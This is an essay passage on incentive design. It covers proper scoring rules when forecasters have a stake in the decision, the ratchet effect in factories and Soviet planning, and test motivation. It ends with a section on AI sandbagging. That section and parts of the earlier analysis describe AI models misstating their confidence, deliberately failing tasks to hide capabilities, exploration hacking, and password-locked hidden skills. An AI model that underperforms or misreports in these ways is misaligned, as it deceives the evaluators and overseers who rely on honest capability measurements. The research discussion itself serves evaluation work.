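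Suppose she tries to do this with a gentle rule that gives agents little reason to exaggerate, approving with a probability equal to the reported confidence. Setting the derivative of the agent's payoff to zero gives r = p + γ/(2β), so almost every agent adds two percentage points to its belief. The overseer can subtract the two points to recover their beliefs, but she still approves an agent with a belief of 0.3 almost a third of the time. If she uses the corrected reports to approve only agents with beliefs above 0.6, she has changed the rule, and the agents will respond to the new one.

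Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no straight-line rule can be best for the overseer. If she never wants to approve agents below 0.6, she can't offer any chance of approval for reports below 0.6, because those agents could get it by reporting truthfully. A straight line that is zero up to 0.6 is zero everywhere and approves nobody. Her best rule therefore has to bend or jump, and any such rule gives some agents a reason to misreport. The misreporting results from the overseer's best choice, which is why Lovén and Tarkoma call it endogenous in their title.

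### Moving the bar

An overseer who wants to approve only agents with beliefs of 0.6 or more might approve every report of 0.6 or more. With γ/β at 0.04, an agent will exaggerate by up to 0.2 to reach that threshold, because (0.2)² = 0.04. Agents with beliefs between 0.4 and 0.6 therefore report 0.6 and get approval. If beliefs range evenly from 0 to 1, a third of all approvals go to agents the overseer wanted to refuse.

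She can correct for this by asking how far an agent at exactly 0.6 would go. The bar belongs at the report r₀ where the cost of exaggerating from 0.6 equals the value of approval:

(r₀ − 0.6)² = 0.04, so r₀ = 0.6 + √0.04 = 0.8

An agent with a belief of 0.7 then reports 0.8, because it loses 0.01 by exaggerating ten points and gains 0.04 from approval, both in units of β. An agent with a belief of 0.5 would lose 0.09 by exaggerating the 30 points needed for approval, so it reports 0.5 and is refused.

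| Agent's belief | Report with the bar at 0.6 | Decision | Report with the bar at 0.8 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | refuse | 0.3 | refuse |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | approve (a mistake) | 0.5 | refuse |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | approve | 0.8 | approve |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | approve | 0.9 | approve |

With the higher bar, the overseer makes the same decisions she would make if she could read the agents' beliefs. If beliefs are spread evenly and the payoffs are as above, she earns 80 points per hundred agents rather than 60. She doesn't need to know how many agents are good, because the calculation depends only on the agent at the break-even belief.

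The method works for other strictly proper scores, but the bar has to be set at a different level. Under the logarithmic score, with the same 0.6 and 0.04, it should be about 0.73, because exaggeration lowers the expected score by more.

Few approval processes switch from certain refusal to certain approval at a single number, and Lovén and Tarkoma show that they don't have to. In this example, the chance of approval can climb steadily from zero at a report of 0.7 to 100% at 0.8. A slower climb causes mistakes. If the steady climb starts at 0.6 instead, agents with beliefs between 0.55 and 0.6 exaggerate by 0.1 and are approved between a quarter and half of the time.

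The higher bar corrects the decisions but not the reports. Nobody reports a number between 0.6 and 0.8, because every agent with a belief in that range reports 0.8. The overseer can't undo this by subtracting a constant, since a report of 0.8 could come from any belief in that range. This doesn't matter if she needs only a yes-or-no decision, but it does if someone else uses the number. Lovén and Tarkoma give the example of a triage score that a clinician reads, and point out that averaging many reports won't remove an exaggeration they all share. The same problem affects anyone who wants to know how able each agent is.

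### When a high report brings a restriction

An agent may also want to avoid the consequences of a high report. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) remark in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* that if a higher report made approval less likely, agents would understate their confidence by the same formula. The worked case below is our own derivation, not a published result.

Suppose a tester asks AI systems how likely they are to succeed at a dangerous task, such as breaking into a protected network. She scores the answers by squared error and wants to restrict every system whose true chance of success is 0.5 or more. A restricted system loses γ, and γ/β is again 0.04.

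If the tester restricts every system that reports 0.5 or more, a system with a true chance of 0.6 can report just under 0.5. It loses about 0.01 by understating its chance but avoids a loss of 0.04 from being restricted. Every system with a true chance between 0.5 and 0.7 gains by doing this, so the tester restricts none of them.

Here the bar has to drop to 0.5 − √0.04 = 0.3. To avoid the restriction, a system at 0.6 would have to understate its chance by 30 points and incur a penalty of 0.09, so it reports 0.6 and accepts the restriction.

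| True chance | Report with the bar at 0.5 | Decision | Report with the bar at 0.3 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | leave free | 0.2 | leave free |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | leave free | just under 0.3 | leave free |
| 0.6 | just under 0.5 | leave free (a mistake) | 0.6 | restrict |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | restrict | 0.8 | restrict |

The sorting is correct again, but the systems between 0.3 and 0.5, which the tester never wanted to restrict, now understate their ability. If one of them reports its true ability of 0.4, because it doesn't work out the consequences or doesn't mind the restriction, she restricts it by mistake.

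### What the evaluator has to know

To place the bar, an evaluator needs to know γ/β, which describes what the agent cares about. Lovén and Tarkoma acknowledge that an AI system's ratio depends on its training, and that the bar is only as accurate as the estimate of that ratio. The next table shows what happens in the approval example if the overseer keeps the bar at 0.8 when the true ratio isn't 0.04.

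| True γ/β | Lowest belief that gets approval with the bar at 0.8 | Where the bar should be |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.16 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | nowhere |

One bar can't suit agents with different ratios. Suppose two agents both have a belief of 0.7, but approval is worth 0.04 to one and 0.005 to the other. The first reports 0.8 and is approved. For the second, the penalty for exaggerating by ten points outweighs the value of approval, so it reports 0.7 and is refused. The two are equally likely to succeed, but the overseer has selected the one that values approval more.

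The same problem can arise with a single agent if its tasks differ in value. Lovén and colleagues derive the same bar for the squared-error score, but only by assuming that approval brings the same reward on every task. If the rewards vary, in some cases no single bar sorts correctly.

### When inaccuracy costs nothing

The last row of the table shows a limit that better estimates can't remove. A report can't exceed 1, so the largest penalty an agent at 0.6 can face for exaggerating is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If γ/β is greater than 0.16, some agents below 0.6 will claim certainty, and no bar will exclude them all.

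The overseer can still sort the agents by making approval less valuable. Lovén and Tarkoma propose approving only reports of 1, and only some of the time. With γ/β at 0.32, she would approve half of them. A 50% chance of approval is worth 0.16, so agents below 0.6 no longer gain by lying. But she also refuses half of the good agents, and the share she can approve shrinks towards zero as the ratio grows. The logarithmic score avoids this limit because a false claim of certainty has an infinite expected penalty, but it still has no effect on an agent with a β of zero.

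Many capability tests are close to that case. They don't penalize failure or ask for a probability. If nothing the system values depends on its score, β is near zero, and even a mild restriction makes γ/β very large. In the restriction example, a ratio above 0.25 is enough to make every bar fail, and with a ratio above 1, even a system certain to succeed would gain by reporting zero. The tester could set the bar at zero, but then she would restrict every system regardless of ability.

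Lovén and colleagues make a similar distinction for training methods. Standard training on human preferences doesn't include a proper score for stated confidence, so if people prefer confident-sounding answers, nothing in the objective limits how much a model exaggerates its confidence. Adding such a score limits the exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it.

For an accuracy score to encourage honest reports, the agent must also be unable to control the outcome. The restriction example assumed that each system tries its best when the tester checks its forecast. Suppose instead that a system with a true chance of 0.8 reports 0.2 and then fails on purpose, so that it succeeds only 20% of the time. Its expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, the same as if it had reported 0.8 and done its best. If it reports 0 and always fails, its squared error is zero, so it scores better than it would by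 being honest, even without counting the benefit of avoiding the restriction.

Raising β doesn't help against a system that can make its false forecast come true by deliberately underperforming. An agent seeking approval can't do the same for an exaggerated forecast, because it can't succeed more often than its ability allows. The adjusted bar is therefore a much more credible defence against exaggeration than against hidden ability.

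### Three goals that conflict

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* considers an agent that chooses its action as well as its report. The agent's three goals are helpfulness (choosing the most valuable action), calibration (reporting the true chance of success) and autonomy (acting without human approval). Lovén and colleagues prove that an agent can't fully achieve all three if its most valuable action sometimes has too low a chance of success to be allowed without approval.

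Suppose an agent must report at least an 80% chance of success to get approval, and the most useful action has a 70% chance of working. The agent can report 70% and lose its autonomy, or report 80% and be miscalibrated. It can also choose a smaller, safer action with a 90% chance of success, report that honestly and get approval, but then it is less helpful. A test that records only approvals and calibration would miss this last response, though the system may be capable of much more than it attempts.

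The adjusted bar doesn't escape the trilemma. It gives the overseer the right decisions by accepting that some of the reports will be false.

This can happen without the agent planning it. If a model's reports are accurate on average but vary a little at random, the squared-error score penalizes high and low reports equally, but the high ones get approval more often. Training therefore reinforces them more, and the average report drifts upwards. Lovén and colleagues prove this for a broad class of symmetric random variation, and report that experiments with several open models confirmed their predictions. They also argue, without training new models, that picking the best of several outputs with a verifier that favours confident answers increases miscalibration.

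### Ways to restore honest reports

Boutilier's solution is to subtract the forecaster's stake in the decision from her payment. The mayor pays the usual score but deducts $9 whenever the ceremony goes to the hall. The deduction cancels the kickback, so the forecaster receives a strictly proper score overall. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that keeps her honest is a proper score minus her stake in the decision taken. The mayor doesn't have to reveal the 50% threshold in advance, as long as the forecaster can later verify which decision the mayor made.

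A forecaster who expects the mayor to rent the hall anyway can decline to forecast on these terms and keep the $9. With scores of up to $100, she would still take part, since an honest forecast earns her at least $75. With scores of up to $10, an honest forecast of 50% would earn her only $7.50, so she would do better not to forecast. Boutilier therefore advises choosing experts whose interests are small or close to the principal's own, unless the principal can require them to report.

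The deduction also has to match the stake. If the mayor deducts $8 instead of $9, the remaining dollar is enough to make a misreport of up to ten points worthwhile, because the squared-error score penalizes small misreports so lightly. Deducting eight-ninths of the stake therefore reduces the largest misreport by only two-thirds. Boutilier shows that if the principal knows each stake to within δ, the reporter can never gain more than 2δ by misreporting. The remaining misreports distort the decisions less than the reports, because they can change a decision only near the threshold, where the mayor is almost indifferent between the park and the hall.

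Most earlier work on forecasts for decisions assumed that forecasters didn't care what the decision was. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) addresses the harder problem of getting people to reveal their stakes in the decision as well as their predictions.

In the approval example, the overseer would charge γ for each approval. Lovén and Tarkoma show that this charge restores honest reports but gives her no better decisions than the adjusted bar, where such a bar exists. Charging an AI agent is also hard when it has no money and someone else has fixed its rewards. In the restriction example, the tester would have to pay γ to every system she restricts.

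Randomised decisions address a related problem, which arises even when the reporter has no stake in the decision. Suppose an adviser thinks that plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has a 10% chance. A manager will carry out whichever plan the adviser rates higher and score her on that plan alone. If the adviser is honest, the manager picks A and the adviser's expected squared error is 0.25. If she rates A at 5% and B at 10%, the manager picks B, her expected squared error falls to 0.09, and A is never tested.

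*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a solution by Chen and colleagues, in which the manager gives every plan some chance of selection. The manager then divides the selected plan's score by the chance that plan had of being selected. If the manager picks the lower-rated plan 5% of the time, its score counts twenty times as much when that happens, so both forecasts matter equally on average. The adviser doesn't need to know the exact chances, provided she trusts that none is zero.

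The drawback is that the manager must sometimes carry out a plan that looks worse. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests scoring the forecasts against an observable proxy for each plan's results. The score then doesn't depend on which plan the manager picks, so she can always pick the one that looks better.

Randomising a decision doesn't remove an agent's stake in it. Suppose the overseer follows her approval rule half the time and tosses a coin otherwise. Reaching the bar then raises an agent's chance of approval by only 50 percentage points, which halves the effective γ/β to 0.02. The correct bar falls from 0.8 to about 0.74, and the largest exaggeration shrinks from 20 points to 14, a modest gain for leaving half the decisions to chance. Boutilier likewise concludes that randomising a decision rule, or keeping it secret, can weaken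 the incentive to misreport but not eliminate it.

Lovén and colleagues suggest having one part of the system choose the action and a separate critic, trained only for accuracy, report the chance of success. The critic gains nothing from the decision, so it has no incentive to exaggerate, but it needs as much information about that chance as the acting part has. If its estimates are slightly off, it will approve some actions that the overseer would have refused. Their other proposal is to bind the agent to honest reporting and pass the tasks it can't do reliably to a more capable person or system. This also preserves honesty, but only because they assume that a verifier can block any false report.

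## Do people hold back when a good result would cost them later?

A system facing a restriction could avoid the penalty for a false forecast by failing on purpose. Workers and managers have a similar motive to hold back output when this year's output determines next year's quota, because a good result would raise later demands. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* describes it as one of the earliest problems in modern incentive theory. It was prominent in studies of Soviet planning, but it also arises in capitalist firms, for example when a factory installs new equipment.

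### Two years on a quota

Suppose a worker can make up to 100 parts a year. The first 80 take no special effort, but she would need at least $0.40 to make each further part worth the effort. On top of her wage, she earns $1 for each part above her quota and loses $1 for each part below it. Her quota is 80 this year. If she makes more than that, next year's quota will be the number she made. Her employer never lowers a quota.

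| | Year 1 output | Year 1 gain | Year 2 quota | Year 2 output | Year 2 gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does her best | 100 | $12 | 100 | 100 | −$8 | $4 |
| Holds back | 80 | $0 | 80 | 100 | $12 | $12 |

If she does her best in the first year, she spends the second year working just as hard for no bonus, because making only 80 parts would cost her $20. Holding back in the first year triples her total gain. In the second year she has no later quota to protect, so she makes 100. An employer who looked only at the first year would estimate her ability at 80 parts.

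The employer may lose too. If he promised to keep the quota at 80 for both years, she would make 200 parts in total instead of 180, and he would pay her $20 more in bonuses. He gains if each extra part is worth more than $1 to him. But once she has made 100 parts, he can save $20 by breaking his promise, since she will still make 100 under the higher quota, so the promise only works if she believes he will keep it.

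In a long job, a good year affects many later quotas. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analysed this case with a model that has many periods, random output and a rule that feeds each result into the next target. A simple version shows how much of the incentive survives. Let the bonus be b for each unit above target, and suppose that each year the employer moves the target a fraction k of the way towards the latest output. One extra unit today raises next year's target by k, the following year's by k(1 − k), and so on. At an interest rate r, these later losses add up to bk/(r + k) in today's money, so the extra unit is really worth

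b − bk/(r + k) = b × r/(r + k)

With an interest rate of 10% and a target that moves halfway each year, a $1 bonus is worth about 17 cents. If the target moves only a tenth of the way, the bonus is worth 50 cents. A worker whose effort costs 40 cents a part would make the extra parts only in the second case.

### Restriction on the shop floor

In *Restriction of Output Among Unorganized Workers* (1931), Stanley Mathewson documented this behaviour in American workplaces. He took jobs as a labourer, talked to other workers and collected more than 200 instances of people deliberately limiting their output without a union to organize it. Many expected their employer to cut the pay per piece if they earned too much. Others feared working themselves out of a job.

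Donald Roy gave a more detailed account in *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952), based on almost a year as a drill operator in the 1940s. The company paid by the piece but guaranteed 85 cents an hour. On well-paid jobs, the operators stopped at about $1.25 an hour, because they expected the company to retime the job and cut the rate if they turned in more. On badly paid jobs, they saw little chance of earning much above the guarantee, so they slowed down and collected the 85 cents.

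A foreman who saw only the output figures could easily have mistaken both kinds of slow work for a lack of skill. Roy could tell the difference because he was doing the work himself and knew when he was loafing. Workers held back on the good jobs because higher output threatened their future pay, and on the bad ones because extra effort earned nothing. Roy's evidence comes from one shop, and it shows what the operators expected the company to do, which may not be what it would have done. More recently, Bellemare and Shearer found significant output restriction in a field experiment with tree planters.

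### A bonus for naming the right target

Managers can protect themselves from high targets by claiming, before production starts, that their factory can't make much. Soviet planners had this problem on a large scale, since they set targets for enterprises whose managers knew far more about what was possible. The planners couldn't just drop the targets and pay for output, because managers at a tractor factory have to know in advance how much steel is coming, and unexpected steel may be of little use.

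In 1971 the Soviet Union began to introduce a bonus scheme meant to make managers name realistic targets, which Weitzman analysed in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976). It had three steps:

1. The planners propose a starting target and a bonus for meeting it.
2. The manager names her own target. The planned bonus rises by β for each unit she adds to the starting target and falls by β for each unit she takes away.
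3. At the end of the year, she gains α for each unit produced above the target she named, or loses γ for each unit of shortfall.

(These letters are unrelated to the β and γ in the approval example.) The scheme requires α < β < γ. In this example, α = 0.2, β = 0.4 and γ = 1.0, the starting target is 100, and the manager is certain she can make 120.

| Target she names | Change in bonus for the target | Change for the result | Total |
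|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | +4 | 4 |
| 110 | +4 | +2 | 6 |
| 120 | +8 | 0 | 8 |
| 130 | +12 | −10 | 2 |

She earns the most by forecasting her output truthfully. Each unit by which she understates it earns α when it could have earned β, a loss of 0.2. Each unit by which she overstates it earns β but costs γ, a loss of 0.6. The total also equals β times the output above the starting target, minus a charge for naming the wrong number. The bonus therefore rewards production as well as forecasting, which closes the loophole that the failing system used. If she named 100 and then made only 100 so that her forecast came true, her bonus would not rise.

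### What an uncertain manager names

Few managers know their output exactly. Suppose this one thinks that any output between 80 and 120 is equally likely. Raising her target by one unit gains her β − α if she reaches it and loses her γ − β if she falls short. With s as the chance of a shortfall, she should keep raising the target until the two balance:

(1 − s)(β − α) = s(γ − β), so s = (β − α)/(γ − α)

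With the rates above, s is 0.2/0.8, or 25%. She names 90, which she has a 75% chance of reaching.

Her figure of 90 is an honest report of the output she is 75% sure of reaching. She expects 100 on average, so planners who read 90 as her average would underestimate the factory. They can get a different number by changing the rates. If γ is 0.6, the chance of a shortfall becomes 50% and she names 100.

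Weitzman recommends basing the rates on what output is worth to the economy. β should reflect the value of a unit promised in advance, α the value of an unexpected extra unit, and γ the harm done when a promised unit fails to arrive. A shortage of raw materials can stop production in many other factories, so γ should be high for producers of raw materials. The Soviet rules required only that α be at least 30% below β and γ at least 30% above it. Weitzman saw no evidence that the planners had seriously analysed how to set the rates.

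The scheme has some of the same weaknesses as a scoring rule. A risk-averse manager names a lower target than the formula predicts, much as the risk-averse forecaster moved her report towards 50%. Being able to work harder also changes the target she names, in a more useful way. Suppose the manager can make up any shortfall with extra work, which is as bad for her as a penalty of 0.6 a unit. The actual penalty is 1.0, so she will do the work, and 0.6 replaces γ in the formula. She now names 100 and always delivers at least that much.

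Weitzman thought the idea could also help governments that hire contractors. When an agency asks what a pilot nuclear reactor will cost, the contractor usually quotes a figure that protects it against overruns. Under a three-step contract, the contractor would be better off giving its best estimate at the start.

### How the ratchet returns

Under the scheme, an honest target pays best only if this year's result doesn't affect next year's starting target. Weitzman knew that planners used recent results to set new targets, but he left the problem out of his formal analysis.

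Suppose the planners make each year's output the next year's starting target and keep the starting bonus the same. The manager who can make 120 earns 8 in the first year. After that her starting target is 120, and she earns nothing extra for making 120 again. Because each year's output counts for her once and then against her, her bonuses over any number of years add up to

0.4 × (last year's output − 100)

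Her output before the final year cancels out. She can set a target of 100 and meet it every year until the last, then set and meet a target of 120, and collect the same 8 for much less effort. Her targets will always match her output, so planners who checked her forecasts for honesty would find nothing wrong, even though she hid her ability by producing less than she could.

Weitzman points out that a manager whose factory can't meet its target may prefer to miss it badly if planners will lower the next target after a bad result.

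The Soviet reform was supposed to reduce the problem by fixing the rates and targets for a five-year plan. Weitzman thought the delay made the ratchet much less serious, since a good year would not raise the target immediately. But the effect depends heavily on how the planners set the next target. Suppose the starting target stays at 100 for five years and the planners then reset it to the fifth year's output for another five. The manager can safely do her best for four years. In the fifth, making 120 earns her 8 but costs her 8 in each year of the next plan, or 40 altogether. If the planners used the average of all five years instead, the extra 20 units would raise the next target by only 4, and she would lose 8 in total over the next plan.

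Snowberger (1977), in a comment also titled *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, began to work out how planners and firms would respond to each other over two periods. Weitzman wrote too early to judge the reform itself, though he mentions reports that some enterprises had trouble understanding the procedure. Grigoriadis states in lecture slides that the scheme did not work in practice because planners responded to good results by raising targets. Lecture slides are weak evidence about an entire economy, but the theory would predict this failure.

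### Do people learn to hold back?

Researchers in a real factory can rarely tell a worker who is holding back from one who is tired or badly equipped. This is easier in a laboratory, where the experimenter can assign ability. Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999) ran such an experiment in China for *Gaming Against Managers in Incentive Systems*, with students and with managers who had dealt with planners in their own jobs. One participant played a firm, knew whether it was highly productive, and chose its output. Another played the planner, saw only the output, and then set an easier or tougher target.

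A productive firm can earn more now by producing a lot, but doing so reveals that it is productive. If it produces as little as an unproductive firm, the planner can't tell them apart. Economists call this outcome a pooling equilibrium because both types of firm produce the same amount and neither can gain by changing its choice alone.

The participants moved towards pooling only gradually, and never completely. Multiplying the payoffs by five significantly increased strategic play at the start. Describing the game in terms of planners and managers also did so for the real managers, but made little difference to the students. Experience of the real situation seems to have helped people recognize the incentive when the instructions resembled that situation.

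Higher stakes changed behavior here, unlike in the die-rolling studies that Abeler and colleagues pooled, where larger rewards hardly changed how much people lied. One possible reason is that a firm can choose a low output without making a false statement.

Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, had participants do actual work, so holding back meant doing less than they could. They found a strong ratchet effect when participants were evaluated on their own output and very little when they were evaluated on their group's.

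The two-year example suggests why. Suppose ten workers share a quota based on their average output. If one of them makes 20 extra parts, the quota rises by only 2, so she gains $12 this year and loses $2 next year. But if all ten do the same, the quota rises by 20 and each ends up with $4 instead of the $12 they would have earned if they had all held back. A group in a laboratory may find it hard to coordinate, but Roy's operators worked next to each other every day and could warn a newcomer who was about to earn too much.

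### Competition for workers and for jobs

Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, tested whether labour market competition changes how much workers hold back. In their baseline experiment, a worker's early choices could reveal her ability to a firm, which could then use that information against her when it set her later terms. The worker and the firm could not make a binding agreement covering both the early and later periods. Workers held back substantially. When the experimenters introduced competition after the early choices, this holding back, known as the ratchet effect, almost disappeared.

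Workers stopped hiding their ability whether firms were competing for workers or workers for firms. When firms compete, a worker who has shown high ability can accept a better offer elsewhere. When workers compete for places, one who hides her ability risks looking less able and getting no offer.

Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, express the balance in a formula. Let h be what a worker gains in future pay for each unit by which others raise their estimate of her ability, and let a be next year's bonus rate. A higher estimate also raises the standard she has to beat, which costs her a. If an extra unit of output raises the estimate by ρ, its effect on her future pay is

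(h − a) × ρ

With h = 0.8, a = 0.5 and ρ = 0.4, she gains 0.12 later for every extra unit she makes today. If she has little bargaining power and h is only 0.2, she loses 0.12 for every extra unit. The same measurement can therefore give her a reason to show her ability or to hide it, depending on who else will reward her for it.

This may be part of why the ratchet effect is hard to find among present-day managers. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2024) used nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019. Companies raised managers' targets after good results, as in the Soviet case, but managers who had done well described their next target as easier to reach, especially where employers could make credible long-term commitments. The researchers therefore rejected the hypothesis that good performance was being punished.

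A target can go up and still become easier. If a manager beats a target of 100 by 20 and her next target is 110, repeating her result would still beat it by 10. The finding is therefore a reason not to treat every raised target as a penalty. But it doesn't rule out a penalty, because some of the good results may have come from managers who were improving. Such a manager could find a higher target easier and still know that a worse result would have brought her an even easier one.

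### Tests that pay nothing

Roy's operators also slowed down when extra work earned them nothing, and many people who take tests are in the same position. A pupil who takes an international school test usually gets no mark for it, and a volunteer in a psychology study often receives the same payment whatever she scores. Neither loses anything by doing well, but concentrating is tiring, and if the result doesn't matter to them, they may not try as hard as they can.

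Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Success in Education*, measured how much this affects comparisons between countries. Pupils at two high schools in the United States and four in Shanghai had 25 minutes to answer 25 mathematics questions. Just before the test, some of the American pupils received an envelope with 25 one-dollar bills and were told they would lose a dollar for each question they didn't answer correctly. The Shanghai pupils were offered a similar amount in Chinese currency.

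The pupils didn't know about the money in advance, so it couldn't have led them to study more. A blank carried the same penalty as a wrong answer, so they had no reason to skip questions they were unsure about. The American pupils who were offered money attempted more questions and got more of them right. The Shanghai pupils did no better with the money than without it, which suggests they were already trying hard.

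Gneezy and colleagues estimated that the same increase in effort across the United States would raise its mathematics result in PISA, the OECD's international school assessment, by 22 to 24 points. That would have moved the country from 36th to 19th place in 2012. Two schools can't represent a whole country, so the ranking is best read as an illustration. The experiment is more convincing because pupils were offered the money at random. It showed that an unpaid test understated what the American pupils could do that day.

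### How much does effort change an IQ score?

Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues (2011), in *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing*, combined earlier experiments on 2,008 people in which researchers offered randomly chosen participants rewards for their performance on an intelligence test. Rewards raised scores by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, or nearly 10 IQ points. The gain was about 14 points for people with below-average scores and about 4 for the rest.

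The researchers also had observers watch short videos of 251 boys taking an IQ test and rate how hard each one was trying. Boys with higher scores later did better in education and work, but this relationship weakened once the analysis accounted for the effort ratings. The scores may therefore have predicted these outcomes partly because they reflected a willingness to work at a dull task. However, a boy who finds the questions too difficult may give up, so low ability can itself lead to low effort.

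Critics later objected to some of the data behind the 10-point estimate. Several of the largest effects came from studies by Stephen Breuning, a psychologist who pleaded guilty in 1988 to charges over false reports of his research. That case is a good reason not to rely on his IQ results, though it concerned drug treatments and doesn't prove that he invented the IQ data.

Newer experiments have found much smaller effects. Bates and Gignac (2022), in *Effort impacts IQ test scores in a minor way*, offered money for good performance in three randomized experiments with 1,201 adults. None found a statistically significant improvement, and the combined estimate was about 0.17 standard deviations, or 2.5 IQ points. People who said they had tried harder scored higher, but the weak effect of payment suggests that effort was not the main reason. Instead, people who notice that a test is going well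 may keep trying, or remember having tried.

The two estimates also come from different groups of people. Many of the older experiments tested children, some of whom already had low scores, while Bates and Gignac tested healthy adult volunteers. Volunteers may already be doing their best, so a reward may add little. For such volunteers, 2.5 points is the more believable estimate. A difference of that size is too small to change most conclusions about an individual, but between the averages of two large groups, it could easily be mistaken for a difference in ability.

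Paying for results is a cheap way to find out whether indifference has lowered a score. It works less well when people stand to lose by doing well, as someone claiming compensation for a brain injury might. In the two-year example, the employer would have to pay the worker more than an extra $0.40 a part in the first year to get her to show what she can do. If she expected to stay for another ten years under the higher quota, he would have to pay more than $4 a part on top of the usual dollar.

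## Do AI systems underperform when a high score would count against them?

Roy's operators held back because they expected good results to lead to a pay cut. An AI system taking a test of dangerous skills can be in a similar position, since a high enough score may lead its developer to restrict it, withhold its release or train the skill out of it. Since 2024, researchers have run experiments to see whether language models also hold back. Some do, but how readily depends on how much the experimenter includes in the prompt.

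### What counts as sandbagging

*AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition of sandbagging, "strategic underperformance on an evaluation". The word "strategic" excludes cases where a model lacks the skill or misreads the question. The definition deliberately leaves open whose strategy it is, because the developer of an AI system and the system itself may both have reasons to want a low score.

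An AI system can score below its ability in three different situations. A developer can make a model look weak, for example by training it to fail certain questions. A user can ask for wrong answers in the prompt, and the model may comply. Or a model can hold back without being asked, because it has read or worked out that a high score would have consequences. Only this last case resembles Roy's operators, because in the other two a person benefits from the failure and the model only carries it out.

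Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, define sandbagging more narrowly, as a model intentionally underperforming to obscure what it can do, often to avoid oversight. The definition excludes cases where a developer disables a skill before a test, though this would mislead the tester just as much.

Training models to perform well makes sandbagging much harder, according to Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, but it may not eliminate it, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that occurs. In Redwood Research's example, a model discovers an unknown flaw in the Linux operating system while reading source code during pretraining, and its developer later rewards it for breaking into Linux machines. If the model never tries the flaw, training has nothing to reinforce, and the model's knowledge of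 the flaw stays hidden. Redwood Research calls this tactic exploration hacking.

The same strategy can keep a model from learning a skill in the first place. A model that avoids learning to do safety research is no more dangerous as a result, but it can't help a developer who was counting on it for that work. Tests of dangerous skills mainly look for skills that a model already has but hides, such as hacking, because it could use them later.

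### Why a developer might want a low score

Developers want the highest score they can get on commercial benchmarks. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Strategic Evaluation* that a company's place on a public leaderboard affects its market position and the investment it attracts. They also prove that a fixed, published list of tasks can't give a developer a reason to improve at anything outside the list.

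A high score on a test of dangerous skills can commit a developer to expensive safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists the safeguards that apply when a model is treated as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons: classifiers that check requests in real time, access controls, and security against theft of the model. After OpenAI determined that GPT-6 Astra might reach the level of hacking ability it calls Critical, it strengthened its internal controls and paused any work with the model that didn't comply with them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that monitoring customers' use of the model takes a significant amount of computing power.

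A developer that wants a high programming score and a low hacking score can't get both by making the model worse in general, because a model that programs well will usually be better at hacking too. Suppose a model would score 90% on a programming benchmark and 70% on a hacking test, and a hacking score of 50% or more triggers safeguards. Weakening the model until it scores 49% on hacking would probably ruin its programming score. The worrying kind of sandbagging is therefore selective, with the model failing only the hacking questions and keeping its commercial value.

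Developers usually test their own models, and Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Opus 5. On automated tests of chemical and biological skill, Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic cited other evidence that Mythos 5 was the stronger model in this field and concluded that Opus 5 stayed below the threshold for novel weapons. That may well be right, but it is a judgement made by the company that would face the consequences of deciding otherwise.

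None of this is evidence that a leading developer has deliberately hidden a skill. OpenAI went against the incentive to report low capability when it put Astra at the Critical level, unless being seen as dangerous also helps to promote a model.

### Models told or trained to hold back

Van der Weij and colleagues showed that AI models can underperform selectively. They instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, among the strongest models of 2024, to do badly on tests of dangerous skills and normally on everything else, and both did.

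They also fine-tuned models to hide particular skills unless the prompt contained a password. A developer could give such a model to an outside tester, keep the password, and still have full use of the hidden skills. The training used artificial questions, but the models also hid the skills on established tests they had not trained on, such as WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge relevant to weapons. So a tester can't rely on secret questions alone, because a model trained this way can hide what it knows about a subject even when the questions are new to it.

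Models could also aim for a particular score, which is more useful for cheating than a score of zero because a zero would look odd in a model that does well elsewhere. Imitating a specific weaker model worked less well, and van der Weij and colleagues call the success "mediocre". To match a weaker model's answers, a model has to make the same mistakes, not just the same number of them, so it has to know what the weaker model would find hard.

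The models had nothing to gain in these experiments. They did what the prompt or the training demanded, so instruction-following fully explains the results. The experiments show what a developer or user could make a model do, but they don't test what a model would do for a reason of its own.

Smaller models can be clumsy at underperforming, even when told to do it. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama-3-8B was told to underperform and picked option E or F on 58% of the questions. This produces a low score without much strategy, and *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) likewise found with small models that it is quite different from working out the right answer and avoiding it.

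### Reading that a high score leads to removal

In December 2024, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, came closer to the operators' situation with an arithmetic test. Before taking it, the models read that a high score would lead to the removal of their arithmetic skill. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reportedly fell from 99% correct to 34%. *Below-Chance Blindness* cites the research behind this result as evidence of "spontaneous" scheming. That word is slightly too strong because the experimenters supplied the motive, though they didn't order the models to fail.

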